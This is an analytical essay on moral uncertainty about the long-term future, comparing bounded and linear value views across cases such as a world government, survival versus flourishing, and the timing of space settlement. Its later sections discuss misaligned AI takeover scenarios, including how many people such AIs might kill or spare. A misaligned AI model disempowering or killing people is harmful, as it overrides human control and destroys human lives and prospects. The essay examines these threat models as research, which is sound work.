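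Moorhouse and MacAskill find the variance and pairwise methods most plausible. On both methods, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on either bounded view. They conclude that when every option is better than extinction, the linear view should have more influence than its credence alone would give it. This supports a k above 1, but it doesn't settle the choice between 30% and the gamble on 80%, because with p = 0.1 the better option under the mixture changes between k = 30 and k = 60.

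### Discoveries about the size of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill object to any rule that equates, across views, the gaps between the best feasible future, the worst feasible future and extinction. On the linear view, the size of these gaps depends on how much of the universe we can affect. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under the extinction-to-best rule, someone who learned this would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices of a known size. It seems absurd for a view on which scale matters to lose its influence because the universe turns out to be large.

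The problem remains for a choice about an amount such as one galaxy's worth of flourishing, where Ord's range of 10^21 to 10^23 stars would change the linear view's weight by a factor of a hundred. The range would make no difference to the choice between a guaranteed 30% of potential and the gamble on 80%, because those outcomes are shares of whatever the total is.

If an everyday difference fixes the scale, cosmology no longer affects choices whose stakes have a known size, but it still affects choices about shares of potential. If ten times as many stars turned out to be reachable, k would be ten times as large, and someone who had refused to risk extinction might then accept the risk. This is easier to defend than the shrinking weight under the extinction-to-best rule, because on the linear view more is at stake in a larger universe, though the case for risking everyone's lives could still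 depend on a measurement of dark energy.

Variance normalisation avoids both effects if the spread is calculated using a person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend this prior because it stays fixed as she learns more. Discovering more galaxies would then not change the normalisation.

But a prior formed without any evidence has to allow for worlds far larger than ours. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument then applies again. They argue that an unbounded view is best served by having most of its influence in those larger worlds, which would leave it very little in ours.

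Even a small chance that the universe is much larger can have a very large effect on variance normalisation. Suppose the simple prior that gave k = 32 also includes a one in a million chance that the affectable universe is a billion times larger than ours, with the same odds of each outcome. The standard deviation of value on the linear view then rises from 0.01 to about 10,000, while on the bounded view it hardly changes. As a result, k in our universe falls from 32 to about 0.00003. If some possible worlds contain infinite value, the linear view has no finite variance, so the method cannot equalise the variances of the two views.

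The argument seriously challenges the claim that treating the two views fairly makes k greater than 1. But it has an awkward result, because the mere possibility of larger worlds reduces the linear view's influence here, much as discovering a larger universe did under the extinction-to-best rule. The argument's supporters can reply that the linear view gets more influence in the larger worlds in return. Whether that makes up for the loss depends on whether trades across possible universes make sense.

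### Why large populations favour the total view

The total view tends to prevail in large populations even at a tiny credence, an effect called overpowering. This might seem to make the choice of normalisation unimportant. In one of Greaves and Ord's cases, an action slightly benefits everyone now alive but carries some risk that no future generations will exist. As the possible future population grows, the action's expected loss on the total view grows without limit. Any advantage it has on the average view, or on a view that counts only existing people, stays below a fixed bound, so the total view eventually prevails.

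The result holds for any way of comparing the theories whose normalisation does not change with the size of the population. The extinction-to-best rule's normalisation does change, because it keeps the value of the best feasible future at 1 however many people that future contains. At k = 1, a larger universe therefore never gives the linear view more influence over the choice between a guaranteed 30% and the gamble on 80%. If a benefit to an existing person sets the scale instead, the normalisation stays fixed, and the linear view determines the choice once the universe is large enough.

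To estimate whether real populations are large enough, Greaves and Ord assume that, barring early extinction, humanity will last a million years, with seven billion people born each century. In their example, everyone now alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If a benefit to an existing person counts equally on both views, the total view's reason for the sacrifice is 99 times as strong as the other view's reason against it. The total view therefore determines the choice if credence in it is more than about 1% of credence in the other view. In their case of settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of the two reasons is 100 million. They don't reach a similar conclusion for statistical normalisations such as range and variance, because the outcome then depends on details such as which options the calculation covers.

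The total view favors caution in their extinction case because the large population exists only if humanity survives. In the choice between a guaranteed 30% and the gamble on 80%, the safe option guarantees survival, and the linear view favors the gamble because it offers the larger gain. So the same mathematics that makes preventing extinction so important can also favor accepting an even chance of it.

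The total view may not be the only one whose stakes grow in this way. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, replies that views which give suffering more weight than happiness are also unbounded. On these views, a vast future can be bad even when it is good on the total view, and the case against it grows with the population too. Even with a large population, which view prevails then depends on how much suffering the future contains and how heavily each view weighs it. His reply has less force in the choice between 30% and 80% if those futures contain nothing bad.

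Greaves and Ord think that overpowering counts against averaging in some cases. For example, a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not decide anything, however high the stakes on that view. But they compare their extinction case to insuring a house, which is sensible even when a fire is unlikely. They argue that an honest enquirer should probably give the total view at least 1% credence, and that its recommendations override only mild preferences to the contrary. The point about credence also applies to the gamble on 80%, but the point about mild preferences does not, because few people have only a mild preference against a 50% chance of human extinction.

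### Whether averaging across moral views is fanatical

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) is more critical of the rule of choosing whatever has the highest average value across moral theories. He calls the rule fanatical because a theory with very low credence can dominate a decision if the stakes are high enough under that theory.

In one of his examples, a person has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory that values one option at 10 and another at 5. She has the remaining 0.001% in a theory that values them at 5 and 1,000,000. The first option averages about 10 and the second about 15, so the rule selects the second, even though she is almost certain it is worse.

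Baker examines several ways to avoid this result. Requiring every moral theory to be bounded doesn't work, because a person who takes moral uncertainty seriously can't rule out unbounded theories such as total utilitarianism. That person could instead be risk-averse about moral value itself, by passing each theory's values through a bounded curve before averaging them. This gives the expected answer in the example, but it can also hide real differences in stakes. If 100,000 is at stake on one theory and 10,000 on another, both end up close to the curve's ceiling, and a 51% credence in the second theory outweighs a 49% credence in the first. She might also be unsure whether risk aversion is appropriate here. Ignoring theories that she knows to be false doesn't help either, because she doesn't know that every high-stakes theory is false.

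He also rejects statistical normalisation. It prevents fanaticism by giving theories equal influence, but it does so even when very little matters on one theory and a great deal matters on another. His example is someone divided equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a jokey religion about taking it easy. Intuitively, she should give far more of her time and money to helping others than to bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence. Baker concludes that averaging is significantly less plausible than rival approaches that avoid fanaticism.

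How far this criticism applies to the mixture depends on k. Suppose someone with a credence of one in a thousand in the linear view must choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that leads to the best feasible future if it succeeds and to extinction if it fails. At k = 1, she should gamble only if the chance of success is above 80%, and at k = 100, only if it is above 73%. If an everyday difference fixes k at 4 × 10^22, a chance of 2 in 10^20 is enough.

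With a low exchange rate, the mixture does not lead to fanaticism about survival, though it can still favour a small chance of a much better future when all the futures at stake are vast. On the linear view, the best feasible future is worth 10^22 common-sense utopias. The drawback Baker identifies is that, at k = 1, this value makes almost no difference to how large a risk of extinction someone using the mixture should accept.

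A person can't simply assume that k is low, either. Baker points out that any moral theory has amplified versions, which rank all options the same way but imply that more is at stake. Because their rankings are identical, there is little evidence to choose between them, so a person should probably give some credence to a high exchange rate.

If she averages over k, the answer depends on which view's units she uses. Suppose she is 90% confident that k is 1 and 10% confident that it is 1,000. If she holds the bounded view's gap between extinction and the best feasible future fixed, the average k is about 101, and she should choose the gamble on 80% over the guaranteed 30% if her credence in the linear view is above 0.05. If she instead holds the linear view's gap fixed and averages the bounded view's gap, the effective k is about 1.1, and she should gamble only if her credence is above 0.82.

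## Preventing extinction at a lasting cost to the future

A society may also face the reverse trade, accepting a permanently worse future to make itself safer. In the Strong World Government case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, forming a global government eliminates a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but the loss of diversity and freedom makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

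Taken at face value, these figures clearly favor the status quo, which gives a 99% chance of keeping all of the future's original value, while the world government guarantees 95% of it. In the paper, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi conclude that the government is the worse option. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short summary of their argument, describes choosing it as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

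### Maxipok and Dichotomy

The case is a counterexample to Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, which is either premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of civilisation's potential. Permanent totalitarian rule over the whole world would be such a catastrophe, so Maxipok does not favour every world government that would prevent extinction. But a loss of 5% is not drastic, so someone who follows Maxipok would ignore it and choose the government.

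Ignoring such losses would do little harm if futures fell into two groups, one with almost no value and one with some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. More precisely, it is the claim that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly bimodal (two-peaked) distribution, whatever we do. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can change the odds of ending up in the low group, and if differences within each group are tiny compared with the gap between them. Almost all the value of the best actions would then come from preventing catastrophe.

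A low ceiling on value is one of three defences of Dichotomy that the paper considers. If almost every surviving civilisation ends up close to the ceiling, the only large difference in value is between survival and extinction. But the ceiling can't be so low that the world has nearly reached it already, because survival would then add little. The other defences are that any civilisation good enough to survive will converge on a near-best form, and that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that a future without them is almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi find all three inadequate, and add that groups with different values may divide the future's resources between them.

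They also argue that uncertainty undermines Dichotomy. If a person is unsure whether value clusters at two points or spreads out between them, her averaged distribution has some probability in the middle. How much this matters depends on her credences. On the mixture, extinction is worth 0 and every saturated future is worth between 1−p and 1−p + p·k. With p = 0.1 and k = 1, saturated futures all lie between 0.9 and 1, so Dichotomy is close to true. With p = 0.5 and the same k, they range from 0.5 to 1. Each is still worth at least 0.5 more than extinction, but two saturated futures can also differ by as much as 0.5.

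### The world government on the mixture

MacAskill and Assadi call the two parts of their formula for an action's effect existential impact, (P_x − P_b)·K_b, and trajectory impact, P_x·(K_x − K_b). When every surviving civilisation is saturated, the expected value of the future if we avoid catastrophe is, on the mixture,

K = (1−p) + p·k·f

The constant 1−p cancels out of trajectory impact, as it did in the comparison between the civilisations at 2% and 20%, leaving only the linear term. The constant remains in existential impact because the whole of K_b is multiplied by the change in the odds of survival.

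The calculations here treat the world government's 5% cost as a loss in how well civilisation uses its resources, so that f falls to 0.95f. This departs from MacAskill and Assadi, who stipulate a 5% loss of value. If the future loses 5% of its value on both the linear and the bounded view, a person should reject the government whatever her credences, because 0.95 is less than 0.99 on both. But on the illustrative curve, a cosmic civilisation would have to shrink to fewer than five solar systems' worth of flourishing to lose 5% of its bounded value, which would be a strange result of a moderate rise in authoritarian control.

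On this reading the two views disagree. The last two columns of the table use p = 0.5 and k = 1.

| | Bounded view | Linear view | Mixture, f = 0.1 | Mixture, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | 0.01 | 0.01f | 0.0055 | 0.0075 |
| Trajectory impact | almost 0 | −0.05f | −0.0025 | −0.0125 |
| Total | 0.01 | −0.04f | 0.003 | −0.005 |

The mixture rejects the government if the linear loss, p·k × 0.04f, is greater than the bounded gain, (1−p) × 0.01. This simplifies to

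p·k·f/(1−p) > 0.25

With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the left-hand side equals f. The government is therefore better if surviving futures would otherwise achieve 10% of their potential on average, but worse if they would achieve 50%. Someone with p = 0.1 and k = 1 should accept the government however good she expects the future to be, because the left-hand side is only 0.11 even when f = 1. She would need an exchange rate above 22.5 to reject it at f = 0.1.

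A more promising future weakens the case for protecting it. A higher f raises the value of survival only from 0.55 to 0.75 here, because the bounded view already gives survival most of its value. But the loss from the government is proportional to f, so it becomes five times as large.

The same reasoning gives the largest permanent loss a person should accept to remove a 1% risk of extinction. If she is certain of the linear view, the limit is a 1% loss. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the limit is 3% if f = 0.5 and 11% if f = 0.1. With p = 0.1, the limits rise to 19% and 91% for the same two values of f.

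The bounded view favours the government only because the civilisation at stake is so large. If humanity were going to stay around one star as a common-sense utopia, a 5% loss of flourishing would lower its bounded value by about 0.008, almost exactly as much as a 1% risk of extinction would.

The result also assumes that surviving futures contain nothing bad. MacAskill and Assadi argue that badness has no limit even if goodness does. They calculate that, on a view where value has a low upper bound and no lower bound, survival has negative expected value if the chance that civilisation will devote all its accessible resources to producing bad things is more than about 1 in 10^22. K_b would then be negative, and preventing extinction would do harm in expectation even if it did not lower the future's quality.

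### Whether the loss would last

The 5% loss matters this much only if it is permanent. At the *Existential Choices Symposium*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that changes to values and institutions are far more likely to fade over time than extinction, which is forever. MacAskill replied that lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave, is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. He said it could happen if advanced AI enforced institutions indefinitely, or if groups that settled star systems could defend them against any attacker. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

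Suppose the world government has a 50% chance of lasting forever, and that its effects fade if it doesn't. The expected loss is then 2.5% instead of 5%, and the threshold for rejecting it rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the mixture now favours the government even if f = 0.5. If the chance that it lasts forever is below 20%, the linear view favours it too.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

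Bostrom described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample damages it less than it would a strict principle. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that MacAskill and Assadi chose an unusually strong version of Maxipok, which depends on an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy. He is more sympathetic to the weaker claim that most lock-ins which predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, those lock-ins would themselves count as existential catastrophes, and people following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

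This claim is only about most lock-ins, and the world government would be an exception. The mixture creates a deeper difficulty, because a lock-in can be a catastrophe on one view but not on the other. A lock-in that cuts f from 0.5 to 0.04 destroys 92% of the future's value on the linear view and almost none of it on the bounded view. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the future's value on the mixture falls from 0.75 to 0.52, a loss of about 31%, which is serious but much less bad than extinction.

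Cotton-Barratt also points out that finding exceptions to Maxipok doesn't show that people would do better by looking for them. How often the rule misleads depends on credence. With p = 0.1, k = 1 and f = 0.1, removing each percentage point of extinction risk is worth permanently losing up to 91% of the future's share of potential. Someone who holds these values will rarely go wrong by following Maxipok, unless the reduction in risk is very small.

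MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", which are events where the decisions made about them could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If f = 0.1 and k = 1, a permanent 5% loss in how well civilisation uses its resources lowers expected value by about 0.45% when p = 0.5, which is enough to meet this threshold. The same loss is below the threshold when p = 0.1, because it then lowers expected value by only about 0.055%.

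### A point of survival and a point of flourishing

Few people will ever choose whether to create a world government, but many more have to decide whether to work on preventing catastrophe or on improving the futures that follow survival. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) uses a model to compare these two kinds of work. In the model, the expected value of the future is S × F, the product of MacAskill's Surviving and Flourishing. For simplicity, Forethought assumes that nobody today can change the odds of survival in later centuries.

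Suppose survival (S) is 80% and flourishing (F) is 10%. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to expected value, while raising F by one point adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, eight times as much.

On the linear view, F is simply the average share of potential, f. On the mixture, expected value becomes

S × [(1−p) + p·k·f]

provided that every surviving civilisation is saturated. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the value of survival per unit of probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the value of each unit of f is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A point of survival is now worth about 1.4 points of f, so the priority reverses. No other figures for S and f would put flourishing ahead at this credence and exchange rate, because survival is always worth at least 0.5 and f at most 0.5.

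The comparison changes if, as Forethought prefers, we compare removing 1% of the risk of catastrophe with removing 1% of the shortfall in flourishing. Because the shortfall (90%) is much larger than the risk (20%), this favours flourishing by 36 to 1 on the linear view, and still by 3.3 to 1 on the mixture.

The table gives the value of improving flourishing divided by the value of improving survival. The second row is the main example, and the others use figures from the range that Forethought considers reasonable. The mixture has p = 0.5 and k = 1 in every row.

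| S | f | One point each, linear view | One point each, mixture | 1% of the problem, linear view | 1% of the problem, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.73 | 36 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.90 | 361 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.98 | 9,801 | 97 |

When extinction is already unlikely, little risk is left to remove, so flourishing keeps a large advantage on the proportional measure even if the bounded view has half the credence. In the main example, at p = 0.1 and k = 1, survival leads on both measures, by about 11 to 1 per point and 2.5 to 1 proportionally.

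A higher exchange rate can restore the original ranking. In the main example, a point of flourishing is worth more than a point of survival if p·k/(1−p) is above 1/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 1.43. That means k must be above 1.43 if p = 0.5 and above about 12.9 if p = 0.1. The extinction-to-best rule sets k at 1, so survival stays ahead. Variance normalisation with the simple prior that gave k = 32 puts flourishing ahead at both credences, by about 6 to 1 and 2 to 1, although a prior that allows for much larger universes can reverse this. Pairwise comparison and the rule based on an everyday benefit give exchange rates high enough to restore almost the full ratio of 8 to 1. Two other rules equate the views' gaps between the worst and best futures, or between the worst future and extinction. Both restore the ranking if the bounded view has no floor, but if its floor is as far from extinction as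 its ceiling, both give k = 1 and leave survival ahead.

### What counts as surviving

The value of S can depend on the moral view. Forethought counts a future as a catastrophe if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On the linear view, a common-sense utopia that lasts five billion years around one star is worth far less than that, so it would count as a failure to survive. On the bounded view, the same utopia is worth 0.8 and counts as survival. The comparison of 0.55 with 0.40 avoids this problem only by assuming that every surviving civilisation reaches cosmic scale.

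MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, acknowledges that the definition is also awkward because it counts some AI takeovers and human coups as failures to survive and others as reductions in flourishing. He keeps the definition because he could not find a better one, and because it at least counts the standard AI takeover scenarios, which destroy essentially all value, as failures to survive.

A world in need of rescue may also be heading for a poor future. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe should then be 95% confident that the world was badly run, so the expected flourishing of the future she saved is only 1.9%, compared with an average of 10% across the two states. On the linear view,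 preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what that average would suggest.

On the mixture with p = 0.5 and k = 1, the value of the rescued future falls only from 0.55 to 0.51. The bounded view gives almost full value to any vast future without bad things in it, even a badly run one, so this argument only slightly weakens the case for survival.

The possibility of a replacement civilisation has a larger effect. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that nonhuman life on Earth would develop civilisation if humans alone died out. If the replacement were as large and as good as our own civilisation would have been, a bioweapon that killed every human would cause no lasting loss on either view. In the world government case with f = 0.1, p = 0.5 and k = 1, the government would be the worse choice under the mixture if the chance of replacement were above about 55%.

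### Neglectedness and tractability

Where effort does the most good depends on neglectedness and tractability as well as scale. Forethought estimates that lost flourishing is a problem on the order of 100 times the scale of non-survival, and that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable. The figures for neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, so any advantage of working on flourishing has to come from scale. Giving credence to the bounded view reduces that advantage.

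The claim about neglectedness rests partly on how much people would pay to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. From this figure, Forethought calculates that the US should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. No similar demand exists for putting distant stars to good use. At the symposium, Tremlett doubted that the $10 million figure could support this calculation, because officials designed it for much smaller trade-offs.

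Forethought is least confident about the tractability of work on flourishing, and writes that if the case for that work fails, it "probably fails here". People may be easier to persuade about a danger to their own lives than about something they don't care about yet, and some will oppose improvements that go against their interests. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research into making AI safe, but work on space settlement or the rights of AI systems usually needs regulation, often across several countries. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* made the similar point that Maxipok seems easier to coordinate around because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world even if they disagree about almost everything that should happen afterwards.

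Forethought's researchers still expect some progress to be possible. If returns to effort are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable than a typical one would need about a thousand times the resources to achieve 10% progress. They think such extreme cases usually have an identifiable cause, such as the lack of any plan of attack, and they don't find one in the main areas of work on flourishing. They were also very sceptical about early work on AI takeover, and say that years of research and new organisations proved them wrong. But that work took many years to produce results, and they warn that similar work on flourishing could come too late to influence the arrival of superintelligent AI. Work on flourishing looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

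## Staying in the solar system, or leaving it later

The world government case was based on the assumption that a surviving civilisation will fill the reachable universe. Such a civilisation might instead last for billions of years without leaving its star, or leave only after a very long wait.

### One star or many

Suppose civilisation is certain to survive. It can remain a common-sense utopia in the solar system, or spread across the affectable universe and achieve a share f of potential. Leaving raises its value from 0.8 to 1 on the bounded view and from 10^-22 to f on the linear view, so the mixture gains

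0.2·(1−p) + p·k·f

Leaving raises both terms, so a person who could leave without giving anything up or taking any risk should do so whatever her credences. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the linear term contributes more than the bounded term only if f is above 0.2. At f = 0.1, the bounded term contributes 0.10 and the linear term 0.05. With p = 0.1 and k = 1, the bounded term contributes more however well people use the stars. With p still at 0.1 and f = 0.1, the linear term contributes more only if k is above 18.

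These results depend on the score for common-sense utopia, although that score made almost no difference to the choice between civilisations at 2% and 20% of potential. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, f must exceed the ceiling minus that score. This threshold would be 0.5 if common-sense utopia scored 0.5, and 0.05 if it scored 0.95.

Settling a hundred solar systems to the standard of common-sense utopia raises the bounded value to 0.9975, so most of the bounded gain comes from the nearest stars. After that, with p = 0.5 and k = 1, the linear term accounts for most of the remaining gain if f is above 0.0025. The bounded view therefore gives people a good reason to settle nearby stars, but the case for expanding to 20 billion galaxies depends almost entirely on the linear view.

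The distinction matters if expansion is dangerous. Someone who held only the bounded view would accept up to a 20% risk of extinction to go from one star to a cosmic civilisation. On a mixture of the bounded and linear views, with p = 0.5, k = 1 and f = 0.1, the limit is 27%. Someone certain of the linear view would accept almost any risk. Once people have settled a hundred solar systems, the limit for going further falls to 0.25% on the bounded view and about 9% on the mixture.

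Ord points out that expanding into independent settlements would also make civilisation much more robust to disasters, because it could survive the loss of any one of them. If a civilisation around one star had a 10% chance of dying out before it achieved much, staying would be worth only 0.72 on the bounded view. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the linear term would then contribute more only if f were above 0.28. Ord also warns that a civilisation's values could drift over such timescales until its original aims fail, though he finds it unclear whether this would generally be for better or worse.

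### AI takeovers that spare humanity

People might also stay around one star because an AI has taken the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligent AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but conserves our species "as we have done with giant pandas". The paper classes this as an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that, from many perspectives, a misaligned takeover is very unlikely to have exactly zero value, which is one reason the paper defines failing to survive more loosely.

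If the AI does nothing valuable with the stars, the loss is nearly total on the linear view, because humanity would keep only one star in 10^22. Measured by energy, humanity's share would be about one part in 10^20, which is the Sun's share of the power available in the affectable universe by Ord's figures.

The bounded view's verdict depends on how many people the AI spares, how well they live and how long they survive. The table assumes that everyone is as well off as in a common-sense utopia, so r is proportional to the total number of years lived. The last column compares each outcome with a cosmic human civilisation at f = 0.1, using p = 0.5 and k = 1.

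| What humanity keeps | r | Bounded value | Loss on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billionth of all stars, used perfectly | 10^13 | almost 1 | 9% |
| 100 billion people for 5 billion years | 1 | 0.8 | 27% |
| 8 billion people for 5 billion years | 0.08 | 0.24 | 78% |
| A million people for 5 billion years | 10^-5 | 0.00004 | almost 100% |
| 8 billion people for 300 years | 5 × 10^-9 | 0.00000002 | almost 100% |

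On the linear view, the loss is almost 100% in every row. On the bounded view, a billionth of the stars is as good as all of them, but a small reserve of contented people is almost as bad as extinction.

The score of 0.8 also assumes that people under AI rule can have everything a common-sense utopia offers. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the utopia's inhabitants as living on Earth "or beyond if they choose", and a conserved humanity might not have that freedom. Someone who thinks self-government is an important part of a good life would score the outcome lower, even if everyone were healthy and happy.

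Researchers disagree about whether an AI would spare anyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author calls low-effort and very speculative, estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people in expectation. The main reason to expect survivors is that keeping people alive would take so few resources. It might delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight motive could therefore be enough, and Redwood Research thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have one. They might care a little about humans themselves, or trade with others who do, such as aliens.

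Humans might not survive even if sparing them would require little from AIs. AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or compete so fiercely that none can spare the time. They might also never get around to such a small priority. Killing many people could make the takeover more likely to succeed, and a slight motive to spare humans would not prevent that. A commenter on the post accepted the basic argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

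Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They reject the idea that partial alignment would produce a partly good future. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, points out that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice. There are many slightly human-like preferences, and most of them lead to nothing people would want. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the same site, argues that humans would survive only if they stayed useful to the AI or it cared about them in particular. They could not stay useful, because the AI could always find a better use for their matter and energy.

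The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people who survived could live very well. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract something from them, but a superintelligence would need nothing from humanity, so it would not have that reason to treat people badly. Even if the AI were only as well disposed towards us as we would be towards an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, it could give humanity an excellent life on the resources it set aside. The essay still regards this as an enormous loss, because humanity's small share of resources would limit how far people could develop and, in the very distant future, how long they could live.

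Redwood Research suggests that moderate disagreements about the death toll of an AI takeover shouldn't change most people's actions much, and observes that the future would probably be much less good after a takeover even if humans survived. On the linear view the suggestion is right, because preventing a takeover saves the same share of potential whether or not the AI spares anyone. On the mixture, how much the disagreement matters depends on how the survivors would live. Suppose they would enjoy a common-sense utopia, with p = 0.5, k = 1 and f = 0.1. Preventing a takeover is then worth 0.19 if the chance of extinction after one is 10%, and 0.51 if it is 90%. If the AI would keep only 8 billion people, the two figures are 0.44 and 0.54, so the disagreement matters much less.

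On the same numbers, people with some credence in the bounded view have a reason to make takeovers less deadly, as well as less likely. Turning a takeover that kills everyone into one that leaves a common-sense utopia is worth 0.40, compared with 0.55 for preventing it. On the linear view, making takeovers less deadly has almost no value.

Aliens could make a takeover worse than extinction on the linear view. Forethought gives perhaps about even odds that alien civilisations would settle our part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. An AI that filled the stars with worthless structures would displace some of them. Suppose aliens have a 50% chance of coming and would achieve 10% of potential, and the AI would deprive them of half of that value. The takeover's linear value is then −0.025. With p = 0.5 and k = 1, this lowers the mixture by 0.0125, which is small compared with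 the 0.40 from a humanity that lives well.

### How long a safer start is worth

A civilisation that intends to settle the stars must also decide when to begin. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay forgoes about 10^29 potential lives. He took the Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, to contain about 10^13 stars. If each star could power 10^42 computer operations per second and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17, the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at once. Even if only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than 10^13 lives a second.

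Bostrom concluded from these numbers that safety matters more than speed, although they seem to favor settling space as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the start of settlement only by years or decades. Such a delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the total, while an existential catastrophe loses all or nearly all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His later Maxipok principle also emphasizes safety.

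Ord's calculation uses a different loss, the galaxies that the expansion of space carries out of reach. About three of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe leave it each year.

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| A year | all but one part in 5 billion |
| A million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
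| A billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | less than a millionth of 1% |

The proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light, except at the longest delays. By Ord's figures, a 1% loss takes about 50 million years. On the linear view, a civilisation should be willing to wait up to that long to remove a 1% risk of extinction, if the only loss from waiting is that galaxies recede out of reach.

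The mixture allows an even longer wait. With p = 0.5, k = 1 and f = 0.1, the limit in the world government case was a permanent loss of 11%, and losing 11% of the reachable galaxies takes more than half a billion years. With p = 0.1, the limit of 91% corresponds to more than ten billion years. By then the Sun would have died, and people would already have had to move to another star.

Waiting raises both terms when it increases the chance of survival by more than the small share of galaxies it puts out of reach. If a one-year wait lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, the bounded term gains 5 × 10^-7 at p = 0.5. With k = 1 and f = 0.1, the linear term gains 5 × 10^-8 and loses only 10^-11 from the lost galaxies.

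Waiting causes a greater loss if other dangers continue in the meantime. At a background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a century's wait carries a 1% risk of extinction. On the linear view, that is as large a loss as 50 million years of galaxies receding out of reach. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes a model by Binder that weighs this background risk against the danger of launching superintelligence. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the annual background risk. Receding galaxies add at most one part in five billion a year to the loss from waiting, so including them would hardly change the launch date.

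*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues for a much longer pause than most people consider. If AIs would leave humanity only a tiny share of the cosmos, people could secure far more by waiting, perhaps for as little as a thousand years. By Ord's figures, a thousand-year wait would forfeit only one galaxy in five million. The essay answers the worry about background risk by arguing that nearly all such risks are human-made and that a world able to maintain a pause could probably control them too. This answer is weaker for a danger like an engineered pandemic, which a small group might cause without the large computing facilities that a pause would have to police.

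The two views may agree or disagree about such a pause, depending on how an AI would treat people after a takeover. Suppose that launching superintelligence now is equally likely to lead to a human-led cosmic future or a takeover. A thousand-year pause would remove the danger of takeover but carry a 15% risk of extinction from other causes. If a takeover would kill everyone, the pause is better on both views, because it raises the chance of a good future from 50% to 85%.

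But if a takeover would leave a common-sense utopia, launching now is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 on the bounded view, and pausing is worth 0.85. The linear view still favours pausing, by 0.85f to 0.5f. The mixture favours pausing if 0.35·p·k·f is greater than 0.05·(1−p). With p = 0.5 and k = 1, f must be above about 0.14, so a person who expects human-led futures to achieve 10% of their potential should launch now, and one who expects 20% should wait.

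### Pace once survival is secure

If civilisation is certain to survive and reach cosmic scale, the bounded term hardly depends on when it leaves the solar system. At f = 0.1, a year's delay lowers the bounded value by about 5 × 10^-32. A civilisation that waited until it could reach only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still get almost all of the bounded value, although it would lose nearly all of the linear value.

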